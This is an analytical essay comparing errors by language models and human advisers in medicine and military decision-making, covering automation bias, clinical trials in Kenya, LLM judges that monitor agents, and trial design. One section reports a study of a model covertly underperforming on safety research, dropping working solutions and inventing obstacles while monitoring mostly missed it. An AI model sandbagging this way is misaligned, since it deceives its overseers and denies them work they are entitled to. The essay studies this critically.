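Two comparisons suggest that models err differently from people, but both are weak. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The estimate draws ten answers at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, which removes any tendency of particular people to err together. The answer most of those people gave was also treated as correct, so the group could not be wrong.

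Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, and compared this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcomes were the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently answered 50% to every question would therefore have errors with a correlation of 1. Some of the 0.77 must come from the shared outcomes, so it is not comparable with a human figure from other questions.

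*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison from medicine. It compares 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, covering 2,133 written cases, with diagnoses of the same cases by five models that are now old. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both diagnoses being compared were wrong. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the correct one, a single physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time. This shows that physicians and models make different mistakes, but the study did not compare physicians with each other in this way, so it doesn't show how often two physicians make the same mistake.

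Physicians' errors varied enough that pooling their diagnoses helped a great deal. Individual physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and groups of five did so in 22%.

Human advisers have often been wrong together. Several American agencies accepted Curveball's story about mobile laboratories, and in 1914 nearly everyone expected a short war. The usual explanation is groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts to avoid conflict within a group. Models can agree without that pressure. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes trading models that gave matching signals without ever communicating.

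People can also make the same mistakes as one another. Amoei and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 independently developed versions of one program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. Shared training can also lead people to make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, the members of one group that had trained with AI help became more accurate individually, but when their diagnoses were pooled, the loss from overlapping errors was slightly larger.

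So correlated errors are not peculiar to models, and nobody has measured well how much worse models are. Asking one model five times is most like asking one person five times, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging those of different people. But copies of one model can advise a thousand hospitals on the same morning, which one person cannot do. A doctor who underrates a symptom puts that doctor's patients at risk, and a colleague may not make the same mistake, whereas a model that underrates it puts patients at risk wherever anyone uses the model.

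### Wording and amplified biases

People's answers depend on how a question is framed, as Friedman found when he asked officials about both sides of the same comparison. Models have this weakness too, and in some respects it is stronger in them than in people.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the participants and usually endorsed inaction.

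A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however Cheung and colleagues phrased the question. If a doctor asks "Should I keep this patient on the ventilator?" one day and "Should I take this patient off the ventilator?" another day, a model that answers "no" both times has given opposite advice about the same patient. A person could make this mistake too, but the people in this study didn't tend to answer "no".

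The direction of the bias varies between studies. The three models in Spiro's forecasting study overestimated the chance that the answer would be "yes", just as Friedman's officials did. Shifting every answer a little towards "yes" therefore wouldn't fix the problem, because it would increase this overestimate.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, including meaningless ones such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of models cannot be upheld. Their warning applies to any study that gives a model labelled options, and Cheung and colleagues' results may be affected.

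Human framing effects usually have some connection to the content. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, but fewer would push a man in front of it. Both choices kill one to save several, but a person might reasonably think that pushing is worse. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old GPT-3.5 models reproduced this pattern, presumably because they had learned it from people. A surgeon seems much less likely to change their mind because the patients were called A and B. If tests on people confirm this, models and people make some of their errors for different reasons.

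Sensitivity to wording is also one of the easiest failures to catch. An official can ask a model the same question in fifty wordings within a few minutes and see whether the answer changes. This test would not work on a general, who would remember the first wording.

A stronger bias is not always worse. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human rules of thumb succeed in many circumstances, so a bias should be judged by how well it performs. This is close to Gigerenzer and Brighton's position. A strong preference for inaction would help when a false alarm suggests a missile attack, but would do harm when a patient needs urgent surgery. This argument does not justify answering "no" to both versions of one question.

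### Invented facts

In one of the chest-pain cases described earlier, a model cited a normal result for a heart enzyme that nobody had measured. Models also invent references to medical articles. Amoei and colleagues observe that these are hard to spot because they look much like real ones.

People also state falsehoods when they misremember, repeat rumours or, like Curveball, lie. But an honest person who misremembers an article tends to be vague about it, recalling only that there was a study, probably in a British journal, some years ago. Someone who can give the authors, the volume and the page has almost certainly seen the article, so listeners reasonably treat detail as a sign of knowledge.

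Detail is much weaker evidence of accuracy in a language model's writing than in a person's. The model generates a page number as it does any other token, by drawing one that is probable given the text so far, and a false page number is no harder to generate than a true one. A colleague reading the model's note about the heart enzyme would naturally infer that somebody had run the test.

This is a difference in kind under the third heading, because it defeats a check that works on honest people. Some other checks still work, since a program can look up whether an article exists or whether the hospital's records contain the enzyme result. Invented facts are harder to catch when there is no record to look up, as with a claim about what a foreign leader privately intends.

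### Recitation in place of reasoning

In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran with language models, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They take this as a sign that the model was reciting history instead of working out a move. They connect it with research from MIT and Boston University, which found that models do worse on familiar tasks when the usual assumptions change.

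The evidence is thin. League and Dawson describe their testing as limited and don't give the number of games. A model told to play Napoleonic France might also treat the historical invasion as part of the role.

People also rely on the past. British intelligence overcorrected for an earlier mistake about Iraq's weapons, and armies have a reputation for preparing to fight the previous war. But people usually err by learning too much from how the last case ended. Anyone who knows enough history to play Napoleon knows that the invasion of Russia destroyed his army, and would probably try something else. A model that repeats the invasion copies what Napoleon did without taking into account how it ended.

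If this happens in general, a model would do well on past crises and badly on a new one that merely resembled them, so testing it on historical cases would overstate its skill. A better test would change one decisive fact in a real crisis, such as which side had the stronger army, to see whether the model's advice changes. People should take the same test, since much expert advice may also be recited from memory.

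### Missing indecision

*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study in which Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State asked several leading models to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. Hundreds of people had faced the same choices in earlier research.

In some versions, the models could choose to flip a coin. People often expressed indecision, but the models almost never chose the coin and picked a patient with confidence. They also tended to base their decision on a single trait, such as drinking, whereas people weighed several.

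Friedman's officials were overconfident too, so confidence alone does not set models apart. People also often choose on the basis of a single trait, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, whose take-the-best rule describes this. It does seem new that the models show no hesitation over a question of values, which may have no correct answer.

Hosseini suggests that the people may have chosen the coin because they did not want to be responsible, so they were not necessarily expressing doubt. They were not described as having medical training, so a transplant committee might behave differently. The university's announcement gives no percentages.

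Even so, the difference could matter a great deal across many decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 similar pairs of patients, 60% of people would give the kidney to the younger patient and 40% to the older one. A model that always picks the younger patient agrees with the majority every time, and no single decision looks unreasonable. But about 400 older patients would receive a kidney if a different person made each decision, and none would if the model made them all.

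Models may also give inconsistent advice. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear scenarios, models often gave different recommendations when asked the same question again. A human adviser who is torn between two options usually says so, but a model may firmly recommend one today and the other tomorrow. An official who asks only once will not know that the choice was close.

### Consistent and erratic failures

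An adviser can be consistently wrong or unpredictable. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, separates these two failures using the same equation that split a doctor's errors into bias and noise. It defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. The doctor, with a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 66.7, has an incoherence of 66.7/466.7, or 14%.

In all the tasks the paper covers, models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several experiments they were less coherent than smaller ones. This is evidence against the view that capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, since their behaviour on long tasks looks more inconsistent than that.

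Incoherence can rise even when a model improves. If the doctor's squared bias fell from 400 to 100 and the variance stayed the same, the estimates would be better, but incoherence would rise from 14% to 40%. Judging whether long tasks are more dangerous therefore also requires the total error.

Tired people also become erratic, so the pattern across cases may look similar, but the causes differ. A surgeon gets worse with the hours worked, and colleagues can see how long the shift has been and notice signs of tiredness. A model begins each task fresh but becomes more erratic as the task gets longer, presumably because each step builds on earlier ones and an early slip affects all that follow. People who carry out long plans have the same problem, as American analysts discovered in Iraq when they based one judgement on another.

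Erratic errors are easier to deal with than consistent ones as long as somebody can repeat the task and compare the answers, but repetition doesn't help once a model has acted. If an agent managing wartime supplies sends ammunition to the wrong port, it won't matter that the agent would have chosen the right port on four other occasions.

### Undisclosed underperformance

The failures described so far could all happen to an adviser that is doing its best, but *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model drop working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when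 it was described as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

OpenAI associated the drop with ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. The company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

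Officials who dislike a policy do much the same when they lose the file, raise legal difficulties or ask for another study. Ministers have long complained about this, and a general with doubts about a war can plan it slowly. An official's motives are at least familiar, and colleagues may know about the doubts. But an official who stalls is one of many, while every copy of a model may stall on the same kind of task.

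Most items went unfinished under both descriptions, so a user who saw one unfinished item could not tell whether the model had held back. If the items were independent, a study would need about 500 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%.

Yet OpenAI could run that experiment because it could give a model the same task twice, with a different purpose each time and no memory of the first attempt. A minister cannot test an official this way, since the official would remember. This kind of failure may therefore be easier to expose in a model than in a person, provided that somebody suspects it and knows which two descriptions to compare. The experiment concerned coding, and it is not known whether models also hold back when giving medical or military advice.

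### Which differences survive

People show omission bias, overconfidence, reliance on precedent and covert reluctance, and models may have these failings to a greater or lesser degree. Two other differences seem more fundamental. One model can make the same mistake everywhere at once, which no human adviser can do, and users can't rely on its detailed statements as they could on an honest person's. Sensitivity to meaningless labels is probably a third, but confirming this would require a comparison with people.

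Some evidence also supports Khlaaf and Myers West's word "unpredictably". Cheung and colleagues' findings alone would suggest that models are reluctant to act in a crisis, but in Payne's wargames no model made a concession and most used nuclear weapons. The tasks and models were different, and people also behave differently in a dilemma and in a game. But we have long experience of how cautious doctors and aggressive generals behave in different situations, and very little experience of models, which developers replace every few months.

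Some differences between models' errors and people's are useful, because neither could correct the other if they made identical mistakes. Zöller and colleagues found that adding one physician's diagnoses to those of any of the five models made the result more accurate, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. However, the physician and the model had answered separately. Amoei and colleagues cite 58 cases from a trial in which a model answered either before or after a clinician. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second.

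## How an error turns into harm

An adviser who is often wrong does no harm if nobody acts on the advice, while one who is seldom wrong can be dangerous if the mistakes take effect before anyone notices them. Suppose an adviser handles *N* cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong. People stop a share *c* of those errors in time, and each remaining error does *h* units of harm. The total is then

$$\text{harm}=N\,e\,(1-c)\,h$$

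An adviser that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if people catch a smaller share of them. For example, if adviser A is wrong in 2% of 1,000 cases and people catch 95% of its 20 errors, one gets through. If adviser B is wrong in only 1% of those cases but people catch just half of its 10 errors, five get through. Assuming every error would do the same harm, B does five times as much harm as A.

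The table compares four errors by who acts on them, how far they reach, how fast they take effect, whether anyone can undo them, and who can stop them.

| Error | Who acts on it | Reach | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless blood test | A doctor or nurse | Possibly thousands of patients a day | Minutes to hours | Mostly, unless a false alarm leads to treatment | The doctor or the patient |
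| Missed heart attack | Nobody has to | One patient, or many if hospitals share a model | Hours to days | Partly, if someone notices early | Another doctor, or the patient by coming back |
| Wrongly chosen target | An officer, then a crew | Perhaps hundreds of targets on one list | Minutes to days | Not after the strike | The officer or the crew |
| Nuclear launch | In some states, a single leader | Millions of people | Minutes | No, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile | Very few people |

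A missed heart attack harms the patient without anyone having to act on the error. If a hospital requires a doctor's signature on every test a model proposes, the doctor will stop some needless tests. This requirement won't help when the model leaves out a necessary test, because there is no proposal to sign. In the NOHARM benchmark, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

A person's approval also means little if they have no time to think. An officer who has an hour to approve 300 targets can spend only 12 seconds on each, even though a person has officially authorised every strike.

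Nor does a model need formal authority to have influence. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan, read a model's feedback and could then revise the plan if they wished. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

### Does a person in charge remove the danger?

The usual safeguard is to let the model advise and a person decide. That person can show automation bias, accepting the model's advice when their own evidence should have led them to reject it. They can also ignore advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call automation neglect.

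Automation bias is much older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. In those studies, people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to, as they would in an emergency department or a war room.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had made up, but that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ten correct suggestions had been enough to win the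 radiologists' trust, though a real product that was wrong this often would presumably lose it eventually.

The best-known early trial with a language model found something closer to neglect of the model's advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

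The doctors would have scored far higher if they had copied GPT-4's answers, so they can't have been deferring to it much. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the researchers had refined its prompt while the doctors had to write their own. GPT-4's 92% also comes from three runs on six cases, and the model is long obsolete.

Radiologists can be just as reluctant to rely on a model. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a chest X-ray model that outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists. Showing radiologists the model's output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

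Later trials have found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher in a 2025 trial about managing patients, though they took longer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 clinicians and found that an AI opinion improved their diagnoses whether it came before or after their own. Doctors working with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial, so there is little sign that the doctor adds accuracy on average on written cases. A doctor might still catch a rare disastrous error, but these trials were too small to show it.

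What doctors do when the model is wrong matters more for safety. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so the loss could be even larger for doctors who read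 the advice.

Every group in that trial worked with ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether flawed advice is worse than none. The trial does show that trained doctors failed to correct many of the model's mistakes.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both faults at once. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answers with sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the advice did more good than harm unless losing a right answer matters nearly five times as much as gaining one. But the paper's counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help.

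When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, asking models to cite their evidence, a popular remedy for invented facts, could make the remaining errors harder to resist.

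Another remedy is to have doctors commit to a judgement before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more when they saw the recommendation first.

Hospitals could also display a reliability rating beside the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. However, the researchers had planted the errors, so the rating models weren't especially likely to make them too. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the light might well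 be green for a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own.

Doctors may copy from chatbots less at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not reveal a doctor who deferred only occasionally, when the chatbot happened to be wrong.

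There is less evidence about national security. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might make officers more trusting without making them better judges of the advice. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI instead of teaching anyone.

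### Trials with real patients

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to ask. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, to its medical records system.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the first version of the tool. The reviewers judged 115 of its responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 67 of those cases. Follow-up found no patient whom that advice had harmed. The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original plan in 118 visits.

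Penda's own staff had found no unsafe responses in an internal audit of 100 cases from the first version, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about three in 10,000. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards, like the reviewers in Boston who often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was an error.

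The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician fills in the notes. Clinicians must read a red warning before continuing but may then disregard it. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. When Penda telephoned patients later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

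*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and dying. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

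The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician who had the tool and only 24 saw one who didn't. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585.

The trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If failures had fallen by 16%, as diagnostic errors did in the earlier study, the rate would have dropped only to about 1.7%, and the trial would probably have missed it. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so fewer errors could have prevented failure only in the remaining 2%.

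The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to red warnings. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and disregarded 232. The panel considered 716 of these choices unjustified, and at least 634 of those involved advice it had rated safe. Even at the same clinics, the person in charge can evidently trust a model too much or too little. Clinicians adopted more than half of the harmful advice from the first version, but with the second their main fault was not following good advice fully.

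### Using one model to check another

If people cannot check everything, a second model could flag suspicious actions for them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this in a simulated hospital records system, where an agent (a model that carries out tasks itself) looks up results and orders drugs and tests. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct runs, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, ten times the right dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty runs.

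When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not pick out the faulty ones. They did far better when they could also see every action and the data the system had returned. But Ghafouri calculates that even then, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 1% of actions were unsafe.

The base rate explains this, as it did for missile alarms. The 25% figure fits a judge that catches 85% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags about 2.6% of safe ones. Of 10,000 actions, 100 would be unsafe and 9,900 safe. The judge would flag 85 of the unsafe actions and about 257 of the safe ones, so the share of correct warnings would be

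$$\frac{85}{85+257}\approx 25\%$$

If 5% of actions were unsafe, the judge would flag 425 unsafe actions and 247 safe ones, and 63% of its warnings would be right. The same judge's warnings are right more often in this second case only because the agent is worse. As agents improve, a larger share of warnings about them will be false.

A judge like this is still useful because a person could review 342 flagged actions instead of 10,000 and find 85 of the 100 unsafe ones. But people may stop reading warnings if three in four are false. Penda's developers found in testing that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the tool raises too many. One of the six judges was more lenient and flagged only about 1% of correct runs, but it missed 29% of the faulty ones.

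The hardest errors to catch were laboratory values that the agent had misreported. A majority of the judges spotted only 35% of these. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

Combining all six judges helped little because their errors overlapped. Adding a simple rule-based program helped more. It checked, for example, whether the agent had looked up the required laboratory result before ordering a drug. Each rule is precise enough for a program to check every time. Together, the program and a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the faults.

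The 97% is probably optimistic for a real hospital, because Ghafouri planted single errors of eight known kinds, and real agents may fail in ways no rule covers. But none of the six judges was a leading closed model, and a stronger judge might raise fewer false alarms.

### Models in military decisions in 2026

The publicly known military uses of language models mostly concern how to fight a war, not whether to start one. The clearest example is Maven, the targeting platform used in the war on Iran. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes contractors' programs that assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It also describes an American strategy for connecting all the armed forces' information, in which AI organises and analyses incoming reports to speed up commanders'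 decisions.

A model used to choose targets doesn't decide whether to go to war, but it may influence that decision. A leader who expects to strike hundreds of targets in the first days may conclude that the war will be short, as nearly everyone did in 1914.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

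Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. When Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control in November 2024, they referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep this narrower promise even if its leader relied entirely on an assessment written by a model.

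Outsiders would also struggle to check how much a leader's decision depended on a model. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with a Cold War treaty that banned one of two missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable measurement can show a model's influence on a decision.

Human control is a safeguard only if the person has some independent information, time to use it and permission to disagree. Petrov could ask whether ground radar had confirmed the satellite's warning. According to Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed strike. If so, the rules included a person in the process but did not allow him to act as a check.

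### Unchecked leaders and withheld advice

Human leaders can also act with few checks. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A model whose advice has to pass through several sceptical officials could easily be less dangerous than a frightened president.

But the officials provide much of the safety in that comparison, and they could restrain a president too if the law let them. A fair comparison would give the president and the model the same authority. A president still needs other people to carry out an order, and they might refuse. If a government automated their work as well, nobody would be left who could stop a bad order, whoever gave it.

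The stronger objection to caution is that people die when a better adviser is withheld. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that diagnostic errors seriously harm almost 800,000 people a year in the United States, so an adviser that prevented even 1% of that harm would spare almost 8,000 of them. Topol's *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* describes a randomised trial in which an AI program's alerts about heart tracings reduced deaths. The trial shows that software which only gives warnings can save lives, though the program was not a language model.

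The objection is strongest where the alternative is no second opinion, as it often is at Penda. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Penda sees about 1,000 patients a day, so by that estimate, a year without the tool would mean about 1,800 more failures, most of them presumably not serious. But the data are also compatible with the tool causing a few hundred failures a year.

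Hospitals can resolve this uncertainty with larger trials and switch the tool off if the results are bad, but governments cannot do the same with advice on nuclear war. A model that gave good advice might prevent such a war, which would be worth more than any medical tool. But a government could get much of that benefit by using the model only to look for reasons why an alarm might be false, and never to order or recommend a launch. A hospital could similarly let a model propose tests but never cancel them, though this would protect patients only if doctors did not feel reassured when the model proposed none.

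## What evidence would settle the comparison

Hospitals can test doctors and language models on the same patients, but nobody can run an equivalent test with wars. Comparisons in medicine and war therefore need different evidence, although some requirements apply to both.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should get the same cases and information, and each should be free to work in their usual way. A doctor should have reference works and colleagues to consult, and a minister should have a staff. Many studies don't meet these conditions. The doctors in Microsoft's benchmark could not look anything up, and the physicians in the chest-pain study read machine translations in an unfamiliar tool.

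Researchers also have to agree on how much harm each kind of error does before they see the results, because anyone who decided afterwards could pick the winner. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with chest pain, a model misses 2 blood clots and orders 150 needless scans, while doctors miss 4 clots and order 60 needless scans. If a missed clot does as much harm as *w* needless scans, the model's errors do as much harm as 2*w* + 150 needless scans, and the doctors' errors as much as 4*w* + 60. The model is safer if *w* is above 45, and the doctors are safer if it is below.

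The comparison should also test the people who would otherwise decide, such as a war cabinet rather than students. The models should be current ones that a hospital, for example, would buy today, rather than models from 2024. Keeping a model both current and constant is difficult because developers may update it halfway through a study. League and Dawson suggest working closely with the developer or storing a model locally, but they concede that local storage rules out the most advanced models, which may be the ones officials use.

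### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a hospital uses last year's records of 1,000 patients to compare its doctors with a model. The doctors scanned 100 patients, and the model would have scanned 60 of them. The other 40 scans found 3 clots, which the model would have missed. But the model would also have scanned 40 patients whom the doctors sent home without a scan. The model chose better if those scans would have found more than 3 clots, but the hospital cannot learn this from its scan results, however many years of them it has.

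Benchmarks built from records have the same gap. The chest-pain benchmark from Wu and colleagues marks each time a model requests a test that the hospital never ran. This shows how often the model departed from what the doctors did, but not whether it was right to do so.

The chest-pain benchmark also omits every visit without an ECG, because its exercises depend on recorded evidence. This excludes the patients whose doctors never suspected a heart problem, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer found some of the worst misses in that group.

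Following up every patient, tested or not, recovers part of the missing information, because a death or a later heart attack will eventually appear in somebody's records. But it doesn't show whether a test would have prevented the harm. Showing that requires randomly assigning which patients get the test.

### A decisive trial in medicine

A decisive trial would randomly assign patients to one of three groups. In the first, doctors would decide which tests to order without a model. In the second, doctors would decide after seeing the model's advice. In the third, the model would decide, and a doctor could overrule it only in an emergency. The researchers would record each time a doctor did so. Trials with real patients have so far compared doctors with and without a model's help. That comparison is more useful to most hospitals, but a trial can show whether the model is more dangerous than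 the doctor only if it includes a group in which the model decides.

The main outcome would be serious harm, meaning death or lasting disability, within, say, 90 days. It would have to include harm from the tests and from treatment after false alarms. Otherwise, the group with the most tests would look safest. The people judging the outcomes should not know which group a patient was in.

Serious harm is rare, so the trial has to be large. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harm in two groups, the number of patients needed in each is approximately

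$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. To detect a fall in serious harm from 0.5% to 0.25%, each group needs about 9,400 patients. About 47 patients would suffer serious harm in one group and 24 in the other.

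Halving serious harm would be an unusually large improvement. If the model reduced it by only 16%, from 0.5% to 0.42%, a trial would need about 112,000 patients in each group to detect the difference. Showing that a model is no worse than doctors also takes a large trial. If the hospital would tolerate at most one extra serious harm per 1,000 patients, and the true rates are both 0.5%, ruling out a larger increase would take about 78,000 patients in each group.

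These figures assume that researchers assign patients individually. If they assign clinicians instead, as the Kenyan trial did, the patients of one clinician will resemble each other somewhat, so each patient adds less information. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial has to be about twice as large.

Enrolling that many patients is still feasible. Penda's clinics see about 1,000 patients a day, so if every patient took part, a chain of that size could enrol two groups of 9,400 in under three weeks, or two groups of 78,000 in about five months. Five months is long enough for a developer to replace the model. A hospital could deal with this by keeping the trial open and assigning a small share of patients to doctors alone each time the model changes.

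A smaller trial could randomise only the cases where the doctor and the model disagree, because who decides makes no difference when both would order the same tests. Each could record a decision separately, and where the two differed, researchers could randomly choose which to follow. Suppose they differ on 10% of patients, and following the model cuts serious harm among those patients from 3% to 0.5%. That alone would lower the rate across all patients from 0.5% to 0.25%. Detecting the difference would take about 430 disputed cases in each group, which researchers could find among roughly 8,600 patients.

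An ethics committee might reasonably refuse to approve a trial that randomly cancels tests doctors want. A trial that adds tests, by scanning a random half of the patients whom only the model would scan, would probably be easier to get approved. This would show what the scans that doctors would have skipped can find, but not whether the model is right when it recommends fewer tests than the doctor does.

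### When no failures occur

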